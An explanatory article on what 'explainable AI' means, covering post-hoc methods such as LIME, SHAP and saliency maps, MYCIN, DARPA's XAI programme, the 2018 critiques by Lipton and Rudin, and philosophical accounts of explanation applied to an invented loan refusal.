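# What "explainable AI" means: the 2018 critiques and the difference between explaining and explicating a model

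## Black boxes, post-hoc explanations and the call for explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people. It grew quickly after about 2016, as these systems spread into medicine, finance and criminal justice and few of the people relying on them could say how they produced their outputs. Much of the work leaves the system unchanged and adds a second, simpler account of its behaviour. In 2018 several critics objected that the field had never agreed on what an explanation was, and that these added accounts did not explain the systems.

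### Trained models and black boxes

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a label or a risk score. Programmers choose the function's general form, and a training algorithm sets many of the details so that the outputs fit a large set of examples with known answers. How much a person can learn by reading the trained model depends on its form.

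Some trained models fit in a few lines. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) printed one in full in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The model, which an algorithm called CORELS produced from Florida data, predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge could work out any prediction by hand and see which rule produced it.

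A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) examines a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its final layer alone has about four million weights, which connect 4,096 units to 1,000 category scores. Anyone with the file can read every weight but will learn little from doing so, because the weights carry no labels such as "fur" or "wheel", and the effect of one pixel on a score depends on the values of the others.

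Such a network is a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin points out that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to grasp or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could read it if the company published it. Publishing the image network would not make it similarly readable. However, Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so it matters that the CORELS list is short.

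### Three ways of explaining a finished model

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The approach is attractive because it leaves the model unchanged, so the developer gives up none of the black box's accuracy.

Many of these methods fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the black box. A global surrogate imitates it everywhere. For example, a bank might fit a small decision tree to its black box's outputs for all applicants. A local surrogate imitates it only near one case, such as for applications that closely resemble a particular one. Local imitation is easier, just as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve better than the whole curve. But an explanation that holds for one applicant may be wrong for another.

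**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a local surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), where one of their test cases was a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME makes thousands of copies of one message with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model, a weighted sum with one weight per word, to the results. Copies close to the original count for more in the fitting, and only a few words may have a nonzero weight. Those words and their weights are the explanation. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

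LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). Here *f* is the black box, *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the altered copies, π is the weighting by closeness to the original case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. LIME works on any classifier because it doesn't need access to the inside of *f*. In the newsgroup test, the classifier was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages, but LIME's explanation of one message gave weight to "Posting" and "Host", words that have no connection with religion or atheism.

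**SHAP** is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the rule to the features of an input, dividing among them the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output.

In an invented example, a model's average estimate of default risk is 20 per cent, and its estimate for one applicant is 70 per cent. The expected estimate would be 30 per cent if only her low income were known, and 40 per cent if only her missed payments were known. If income enters first, it adds 10 points and the missed payments add the other 40. If the missed payments enter first, they add 20 points and income adds 30. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving income 20 points and missed payments 30, which add up to the 50-point gap.

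Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output. An absent feature must contribute zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect increases or stays the same, whichever other features are present, that feature's contribution must not fall.

The exact calculation covers every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets, so in practice software estimates the values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the many ways to do this. Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so SHAP averages the model's output over the values that the missing features might have had. A common shortcut assumes that the features are independent, but some, such as income and missed payments, are unlikely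 to be.

To make a **saliency map** of a photograph, Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of one category's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The brighter a pixel is in the map, the more a slight change to it would affect the score. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Unlike LIME, the method uses the network's internal weights, but its result is still an approximation, because the derivatives describe a linear function that matches the network only for images nearly identical to that photograph. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

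All three methods are forms of feature attribution, which gives each word, feature or pixel a number for its contribution to one output. They also share an assumption that Lundberg and Lee stated openly: the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but a complex model can be explained with an "explanation model", which they defined as any interpretable approximation of the original. Much of the later dispute is about whether an approximation can explain the original model. Attribution methods are still used despite this dispute. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes local attribution as extremely popular, and *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) presents Shapley values as a convincing way to compute it.

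### MYCIN, which could list its own rules

Programs that account for their conclusions are much older than these methods. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections by applying rules the researchers had gathered from experts. One rule was that if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

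*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN's explanations worked. During a consultation MYCIN recorded each goal it pursued, the rules it tried and whether they succeeded. When the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. MYCIN then printed, in English, the rule that had prompted the question, with the conditions already established and the one still open. Typing HOW showed where an earlier finding had come from. In one session MYCIN's reply began "You said so", because the physician had entered the stain result earlier.

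This involved no surrogate. The rules on the screen were the rules the program had run, so there was little reason to doubt that the explanation matched the computation. But as members of the project acknowledged in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN contained no information about *why* a rule held, meaning the medical mechanism that leads from its conditions to its conclusion. A physician who already knew the rules could do without that information, but its absence was a serious gap for a student.

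### How explainability became a research goal

On 10 August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, invited proposals for a new programme. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), early systems built on hand-written rules could trace their own inferences but were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. The learned models that replaced them were more effective but less explainable.

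The programme's stated aim was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) described the intended user as an expert in the subject at hand but not in machine learning. The call itself gave the example of an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), a set of slides by the programme's manager, David Gunning, listed what such a person would want to ask, starting with "Why did you do that?" and going on to when the system fails and when to trust it.

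The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation can be useful by lowering trust. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to label snowy scenes "wolf". They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the students trusted it. After LIME highlighted the image regions behind each prediction, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The post-hoc explanations helped these students reject a bad model, but this was a favourable case, because they had all taken a machine learning course and a highlighted patch of background could easily reveal the flaw.

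DARPA launched the programme in May 2017 and planned for four years of work. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, report that 11 teams were building explainable systems while another studied the psychology of explanation. In its call, DARPA had outlined three strategies: altering deep networks to learn more explainable features, training models that are interpretable from the start, and "model induction", or experimenting on a black box from outside to infer an approximate model of it, with LIME as the example. DARPA also raised the possibility of using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, but did not discuss there the risk that such explanations could be false.

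The plan for testing also focused on the user. Gunning and Aha argue that an explanation should be assessed by how well it helps its user, which requires experiments with people. The programme's measures were therefore the user's satisfaction, understanding of the system, performance on a task and trust, with the ability to correct errors as an extra. The test of understanding bears on the explanation's accuracy, since someone with a false picture of a system should predict its behaviour badly. But none of these measures compares the explanation directly with what the model computed.

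Pressure also came from outside the laboratories. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the DARPA programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) note that managers could justify a simple statistical model to shareholders and regulators but could no longer justify a deep network. They add that governments and the public had begun to worry about a "black box society". The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and some commentators read its rules on automated decisions as a right to an explanation. Lipton had asked two years earlier how anyone would show that such an explanation was correct and "not merely appeasing".

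By 2018, explanation was a funded research goal and possibly a legal duty, and critics began to ask what it was. Lipton, whose 2016 essay appeared in a journal in 2018, asked what researchers mean when they call a model interpretable. Rudin asked why anyone should explain a black box in high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model might do the same job. Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter, in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), asked whether simplified approximations of a model are explanations as philosophers and social scientists use the word. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, writing on law and technology, asked whether knowing how a model reaches its decisions is enough to judge whether those decisions are justified.

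## What researchers mean by interpretable and explainable

When Lipton surveyed the literature in 2016, he found many papers that called a model interpretable without defining the word. Researchers disagreed about why anyone would want an interpretable model and about what makes a model interpretable. He concluded that they did not share even an unwritten definition, and that claims about interpretability therefore only sounded scientific.

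Others had noticed the problem earlier. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) traces the complaint back to Kodratoff, who called interpretability ill-defined in 1994, and lists rival terms such as "comprehensibility" and "justifiability". According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), a 2017 House of Lords review of AI found that some of its expert witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. The paper adopts a common definition of interpretability, from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition leaves "explain" undefined and doesn't specify which human.

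### Five reasons for wanting an interpretable model

Researchers normally score a model by comparing its predictions with known answers. Lipton reasons that if people still ask for an interpretation of a high-scoring model, they must want something the score does not measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that the need for interpretability arises when nobody has stated the whole problem formally. They think a machine that sorts letters by postal code does not need to be interpretable.

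Lipton lists five motives for wanting interpretable models, the most familiar of which is trust. If trust means confidence that a model will predict well, a high enough accuracy score should be sufficient, and interpretability adds nothing. But trust can also mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand over control to it. A person deciding whether to hand over control needs to know which cases the model gets wrong. If it errs only where people also err, nothing is lost by giving it control, but if it errs on cases that people find easy, a person should keep supervising it.

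Some researchers hope that a readable model will help them find causes. A regression may show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, but an unobserved third factor can also produce an association, so the model can only suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. Others want to know whether a model will transfer to new conditions. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, presumably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on the model to decide who needed urgent care, it might treat them less aggressively, and the prediction would then fail.

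The remaining motives are information and fairness. A diagnostic model may help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if it reveals nothing about how it works. Fairness is a separate concern because an accuracy figure cannot show whether a risk score discriminates by race. New European rules also suggested that people should be able to contest automated decisions. Lipton argues that an explanation used for this must give reasons that someone could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. A list of similar cases does neither, so the same model could be interpretable enough for a doctor but not for a rejected loan applicant.

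### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton divides the proposed approaches to interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else a person can learn from it. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and a model can have one without the others. Three examples illustrate this: a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) that asks at most three questions, a linear model that adds up 5,000 weighted features, and a deep network that classifies photographs.

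**Simulatability** means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person can easily do this for the small tree. The linear model requires 5,000 multiplications, which a person could finish in a few days, but nobody could keep the whole sum in mind. The deep network is far too large to work through by hand. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image network, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one image. At one operation a second, that would take more than 300 years.

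Lipton adds that a large model can need only a few steps to make a prediction. A decision tree that is 20 questions deep can have over a million endpoints, but any one case passes through only 20 questions, so a person could follow a single prediction without understanding the whole model.

**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A decision tree that splits patients by whether their blood pressure is above 150 meets this standard, but even a small tree can fail to meet it. *Interpretability in ML*, a forum post, describes a tree three levels deep that sorts images of digits by the brightness of individual pixels. The tree was right half the time, but the post's author could not see why the training algorithm had picked those pixels.

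The linear model looks decomposable, because each weight seems to show how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome. Lipton warns that these weights are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Vulnerable people may be more likely to get vaccinated, so without those other features vaccination can appear to increase the risk of flu. The deep network's internal weights are hard to interpret individually, but its inputs can be easier to understand than the linear model's. It usually works on raw data such as pixels or words, whereas a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match its accuracy.

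**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on new data. The usual method for growing a decision tree chooses the best next question at each step. It always finishes but may miss the best tree. Lipton wrote that the training methods for deep networks work well in practice, but that nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

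The linear model therefore beats the deep network on algorithmic transparency, but it fails on simulatability and may fail on decomposability. So Lipton rejects the popular claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks. He also points out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

### Four kinds of post-hoc interpretation

People nevertheless explain their decisions, and Lipton calls these explanations post-hoc interpretations because the process that produces a decision may differ from the one that explains it. He lists four common kinds of post-hoc interpretation for models: text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example. The table applies them to the same three models.

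| | Small decision tree | Linear model with 5,000 features | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A sentence can restate the questions and answers that led to the output | A sentence can name the largest contributions but omits thousands of others | A second model usually has to write the text |
| Visualisation | One diagram shows the whole model | A chart of weights is readable only for the largest few | Pictures show which patterns excite a given unit |
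| Local explanation | The path that this case took through the tree | Each feature's value multiplied by its weight | A saliency map or a LIME surrogate, which holds only near this case |
| Example | Training cases that reached the same endpoint | Cases with similar feature values | Cases that produce similar activity in the network's inner layers |

The third row shows why local explanations matter mainly for complex models. If a linear model computes *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, the derivative with respect to feature *j* is always *w*ⱼ. A saliency map would therefore just show the model's weights, whatever the input.

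Deep networks have an advantage in the other rows because they learn internal representations that researchers can visualize, put into words or use to find similar cases. But Lipton doubts that anyone can say when the resulting explanations are correct. In one system he describes, one model chooses actions and a second learns to imitate the explanations that human players gave for their own actions. The second model's explanations may be plausible without describing how the first model chose. He writes that researchers had mostly avoided the question of correctness and sometimes just asked people which explanations they preferred.

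### Suitcase words and a four-way division

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists "interpretability" among what Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called suitcase words, which pack several meanings together. Two papers that use such a word can seem to discuss the same concept when they don't. A related fault is to give a technical meaning to a word with strong everyday associations. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge of AI, and researchers now use the term for making accurate predictions on particular datasets, which can conceal a lack of progress on the original problem. "Explanation" could be misused in the same way if it comes to mean a list of feature weights.

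Lipton and Steinhardt concede that suitcase words are useful in common speech and as aspirations, and that "artificial intelligence" is a good name for a university department. They object to using such words in technical arguments. They support this objection with selected examples, some from their own papers, and say that they do not offer a balanced view of the field.

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, tried to measure the confusion by searching conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in language processing, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science for words containing "explain", "interpret" or "compreh". They looked at which words appeared unusually often within 20 words of a match. Language-processing researchers tended to write about explanation alongside features and examples, and neural-network researchers alongside methods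 and algorithms. Cognitive scientists used the explanation words most, often near "participant" and "task". These counts show that the fields discuss different subjects, but they are weaker evidence that the fields define explanation differently, since people can apply one concept to many subjects.

Doran and colleagues proposed four categories of system:

- An **opaque** system reveals nothing about how its inputs lead to its outputs.
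- An **interpretable** system lets users study and understand the mathematics that connects the two.
- A **comprehensible** system produces symbols along with its output, such as words or images, and leaves users to work out the connection.
- A **truly explainable** system would work out the connection itself, by combining those symbols with a store of knowledge about how the concepts relate.

A system can be both opaque and comprehensible, and its classification can also depend on the audience. A doctor is like a comprehensible system to her patients, because she tells them what the tests indicate but not how the tests work. To her colleagues she may be like an interpretable system, because she can trace the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis.

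Doran and colleagues want the fourth category because different users may draw different explanations from the same symbols. But their reasoning engine would start from the symbols and the stored knowledge, so it could deduce a sensible reason that played no part in the model's calculation. MYCIN avoided this problem because it displayed the same rules that it ran.

### Which of the two is better

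Some researchers treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms. Others rank one above the other but disagree about which is higher. Gilpin and colleagues loosely define interpretability as comprehending what a model did, and they argue that this is not enough. They also call for explainability, meaning that a system can summarise the reasons for its behaviour, answer relevant questions and be audited. In their view, every explainable model is interpretable, but not the reverse.

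Rudin, by contrast, ranks interpretable models above explanations for high-stakes decisions. She calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know. An explanation, as most researchers use the term, is a second model that imitates a black box.

Much of this conflict is about how words are used. Gilpin and colleagues rate descriptions of a system on two scales. A description is interpretable if a person can understand it, and complete if it is accurate enough for the person to anticipate the system's behaviour in many situations. A printout of every weight in a network is complete, but a person can't understand it. A one-line summary may be interpretable but far from complete. The CORELS rule list does well on both scales, and Rudin approves of it too. LIME's account of one newsgroup message is simple but holds only for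 similar messages, so it is incomplete by the standard of Gilpin and colleagues. The classifier is still a black box by Rudin's standard.

Both sides worry about using a simplified description to increase trust when users cannot understand its limitations, which Gilpin and colleagues call unethical. They disagree mainly about what to do next. Gilpin and colleagues want better explanations of deep networks, while Rudin wants researchers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

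### From an algorithm to trust

Even a clear definition of interpretability would not show that it leads to trust. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, argue that much of the literature assumes this link. They reconstruct the reasoning in three steps:

1. If a model is explainable to its users, they can justify the decisions that they base on its predictions.
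2. The people affected by those decisions will trust the model if the justification convinces them.
3. The justification works by explaining the model to those people as well.

Nothing here shows that the justification will convince anyone. Explainability is also not necessary for trust, since people may trust a system because of its past performance or its makers' reputation. And more trust is not always the right goal. In the wolf and husky experiment, the explanations were useful because they lowered trust.

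Renftle and colleagues admit that nobody states this argument in full. They infer it from passages such as one in which Gilpin and colleagues say that people need explainability to trust black boxes. Some of the researchers they quote may believe only that explanations sometimes help.

Their alternative is to start from what users ask. Suppose that a spam filter blocks a message to a user called Alice. She might ask any of these seven questions:

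1. Why did the filter classify this message as spam?
2. How does the filter distinguish spam from other messages?
3. What distinguishes the two groups in the training data?
4. How does the filter work?
5. Does it work like her old filter?
6. Why does it disagree with her?
7. What distinguishes spam from normal email in general?

Renftle and colleagues argue that current methods address only the second question. They say answering the first and fourth requires knowing how developers trained the filter, which feature attribution ignores. The third calls for either training simple models in the ordinary way or answering the second. The seventh is about the world, not the model. The fifth and sixth have trivial answers, because two complex models hardly ever work alike and a user's own judgement will differ from the model too.

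The remaining question is how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people understand. In an earlier, 2022 version of their paper, Renftle and colleagues split this question into two tasks, approximation and translation. Approximation means finding a simpler function that behaves like the model. Translation means putting the model's internal quantities into familiar terms. If the filter's only input is a single bit that records whether a message contains the word "money", translation is trivial. If the input is an abstract number that correlates with the presence of that word, someone has to discover the correlation. If the number correlates with nothing that people have a word for, translation is impossible.

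Whether current methods answer just one of the questions depends on how one reads the others. Alice's first question could also mean "What about this message made the difference?" Renftle and colleagues accept that a counterfactual explanation, such as a few changed words that would have let the message through, can answer that version. But they count counterfactuals and feature attributions as local approximations of the model, so they place both under the second question. Their list is therefore most useful as a way to make developers say which question a method answers.

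### The ambiguity after 2018

Four years after *Explaining Explanations*, its first author, Gilpin, wrote *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) with a different group, including Paley. The paper calls "explanation" itself a suitcase word. Its example is a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger may need to hear that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know which rules it applied and who is responsible for the damage. An explanation that satisfies one of them may be useless to the others.

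Gilpin and colleagues propose something like a nutrition label, which would state an explanation's purpose and rate its interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (depth or detail) and faithfulness. Asking users whether they are satisfied is not enough, because psychologists found in 1978 that people accept empty statements that have the form of an explanation. Gilpin's team warns that such explanations could make people trust a system that does not deserve it. But in their table of ideal ratings, they recommend only low faithfulness for explanations meant to give confidence to people affected by a decision, which comes close to the danger they describe.

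*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, quantifies the problem in 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By its answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined any goal of explainability. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. An error rate of 12 per cent makes the 11 per cent figure very rough, but it could hardly account for the gap between 11 and 77 per cent.

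They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. The respondents named 40 methods in six classes. Feature attribution received 24 mentions, spread over 16 techniques. Respondents could choose several goals. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, 18 to debug a model and 3 to comply with regulations. Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. This is a better sign of confusion than the number of methods, since Moshkovitz and colleagues grant that different tasks may call for different methods. Still, 26 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately, although people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

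As recently as October 2026, Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reported that some authors still distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably.

### Whether the field needs one definition

Researchers may not need a single definition to make progress. Lipton asked only that anyone who claims interpretability say which kind they mean. Researchers who claim a form of transparency can demonstrate it directly, and those who offer a post-hoc interpretation can state its objective and give evidence that the interpretation meets it. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he urged researchers to move past the word "interpretable" and settle on more specific definitions. Rudin thinks an all-purpose definition is impossible because interpretability depends on the field in which people use the model.

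A developer of counterfactual explanations, for example, can define the task as finding the smallest change to an application that would turn a refusal into an approval. Other people can then test whether a method finds that change, even if they disagree about what an explanation is. Moshkovitz and colleagues present counterfactuals as an example for other work to follow and ask researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom.

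Being specific can also settle disputes. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) argues that much of the disagreement over whether neural networks are explainable comes from different expectations. A saliency map identifies the parts of an image that mattered, which is enough for some researchers. Others also want to know how the network used those parts, which the map does not show.

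However, a clear goal may still leave more than one possible explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) concerns mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal steps by which a network computes its output. It describes a dispute in that field that ended once researchers clarified what their explanations were for. But in its experiments, many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour met the same strict criteria.

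Some researchers still want a common definition, partly because it would make standards and audits easier to write. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four existing definitions. One requires an explanation to make any representative of its audience understand the matter, while another requires only that it contribute to understanding. The paper's combined version defines an explanation as information that contributes to a representative's understanding of something, in a given context and with a given goal. Anyone who applies this definition must still specify the audience, the thing explained, the context and the goal, which are much the same details that Lipton and Moshkovitz ask for.

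Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability lacks the clear measure of success that deep learning had, where anyone could see whether predictions had improved. They are responding to the more permissive view that researchers should keep inventing methods and let agreement follow, as theory followed practice in deep learning. Vague terms also make failure hard to establish. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) charges that some defenders of the field exploit this ambiguity to shift their position when critics challenge them. A definition stated in advance would prevent this, even if it applied to only one paper.

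Researchers can make their claims testable in this way, but they cannot control how other people understand the word "explanation". Even if a researcher defines it as a list of feature weights, a loan applicant who is promised an explanation will probably expect to learn why the bank refused her.

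## What counts as an explanation

Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have tried to say what a good answer to a "why" question contains. Most agree that true statements can fail to explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species accurately without explaining why it looks or behaves as it does. Philosophers disagree about what turns a description into an explanation, so a loan applicant who asks why a bank refused her would get different answers under different accounts.

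Suppose an applicant called Dana earns $28,000 a year, missed two card payments last year and rents her home. The bank uses a neural network to estimate each applicant's risk of default and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20 per cent. The network's estimate for Dana is 32 per cent. If she had missed no payments, it would have been 17 per cent, and if she had earned $45,000, it would have been 19 per cent. The network receives no information about housing and always gives the same estimate for the same application.

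### Five accounts of one refusal

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that an explanation is a deductive argument. Its premises must be true, they must entail a statement of what happened, and at least one of them must be a law of nature that the deduction requires. An astronomer can explain the position of Mars by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's earlier position and velocity. In Dana's case, the premises would be every weight in the network, the bank's 20 per cent limit and the contents of her application. Hempel thought such an argument gives understanding because it shows that the outcome was to be expected. He later added a version in which a statistical law must make the outcome likely but not certain.

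Some valid deductions explain nothing. A flagpole's height and the sun's angle determine the length of its shadow. Anyone who knows the angle and the shadow's length can deduce the height, but the shadow does not explain why the flagpole is that tall. An auditor who knew Dana's estimate, the weights and the rest of her application might be able to deduce her income, but the estimate is not the reason she earns $28,000. A deduction can also rest on something irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so it follows that he will not, but the pills have nothing to do with it.

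Salmon proposed in 1971 that explanations consist of statistics. To explain an outcome, one states how common it is overall, sorts the population by every factor that changes its probability, and says which group the case belongs to. Perhaps the bank refuses 30 per cent of all applicants but 90 per cent of those who, like Dana, have low incomes and missed payments. It may also refuse renters more often than owners. If that is only because renters earn less, the difference will disappear among people with the same incomes and payment records, and Salmon would leave renting out of the explanation. Because the network treats identical applications alike, sorting until no further factor changes the rate would produce groups in which the bank refuses everyone or no one.

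Such statistics often fit more than one set of causes. The bank's figures would look the same whether low income caused both renting and refusal, or renting lowered people's incomes, which then caused the refusals.

By 1984 Salmon held that an explanation must trace physical processes and the points at which they meet and change each other. A moving billiard ball is a causal process because a chalk mark on it stays there as it moves, but a shadow is not, because a change to its shape does not last. On this account, we would explain the bank's refusal of Dana by tracing electrical signals in its computers. But her name passes through those computers along with her income, and the account does not show which of them mattered. Critics raised the same problem about the billiard ball, whose chalk mark travels with it but does not affect where it goes. Later philosophers known as the new mechanists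 look instead for the parts and activities that together produce an outcome. In a neural network, these could be its units and the signals between them.

James Woodward identifies what mattered to an outcome by considering what would have happened if something had been different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), *C* causes *E* on his account if some possible intervention on *C* would change *E* or its probability. An intervention is a change to *C* that can affect *E* only through *C*, as in a randomised experiment. An explanation needs a general relation, *E* = *f*(*C*), and the actual value of *C*. Together these must yield the actual value of *E*, and the relation must also show how *E* would differ if *C* did.

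The bank could apply this account to Dana by changing one entry in her application at a time and running the network again. It would find that removing the missed payments or raising her income to $45,000 brings her under the limit, while changing her name makes no difference. Such relations may hold only within a range. Hooke's law describes a spring's pull only until the spring is stretched too far. Similarly, a rule that each missed payment adds 7.5 points to the estimate might hold for two payments and fail for ten. An intervention also leaves the mechanism unexplained, much as a drug trial can show that a drug works without showing how.

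The pragmatic account, whose best-known defender is Bas van Fraassen, treats an explanation as an answer to a particular person's question. AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation* lists the three parts he found in a why-question: a topic, a set of alternatives the asker has in mind, and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact would count as an answer. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) describes a man who says he made his tower 175 feet tall because he built it in 1930, when Marie Antoinette would have been 175. An engineer asking about the tower's height might have wanted to know how the foundations could support it.

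Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that if context alone decides what is relevant, anything can explain anything. A bank could then cite Dana's star sign to a customer who believes in astrology. They argued that if van Fraassen ruled such answers out, he would have to admit that a good theory has some objective merit beyond fitting what people observe, which he did not want to do.

| Account | Why did the bank refuse Dana? |
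|---|---|
| Deduction from laws | The weights, the 20 per cent limit and her application together entail a refusal |
| Statistical relevance | She belongs to a group with a 90 per cent refusal rate, compared with 30 per cent overall |
| Causal mechanism | Signals carrying her data passed through the network and produced an estimate of 32 per cent |
| Intervention | She would have got the loan if she had missed no payments or earned $45,000 |
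| Pragmatic | The answer depends on who is asking and what they expected to happen instead |

All of these answers can be true at once. But Dana could not follow the deduction, and she can learn what would have changed the result only from the intervention.

### What people expect from an explanation

If a good explanation depends on the person asking, it helps to know what people usually ask for. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and discussed those he judged current and relevant. He had found in an earlier small sample that researchers in explainable AI seldom drew on this work. He thinks they mostly relied on their own intuitions, although the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

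His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If Elizabeth opens a door, "because she was hot" explains why she did not leave it closed. It does not explain why she opened the door instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for both. Dana's question also changes with the foil:

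- **Why did the bank refuse me instead of approving me?** Her income and her missed payments are both good answers, since a change in either would have got her the loan.
- **Why did it refuse me but approve my brother?** If he earns the same but missed no payments, only the missed payments answer this.
- **Why did it refuse me this year but approve me last year?** If her application was the same last year but the bank's limit was 35 per cent, the only answer is the new limit.

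A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for a full explanation, because the answer only has to give the difference between two cases. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", the program need only mention the animal's six legs, not its eyes or wings. People often leave the foil (here, "spider") unstated, so a system has to ask for it or guess. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions have no foil and come from simple curiosity about how a fact fits into the world.

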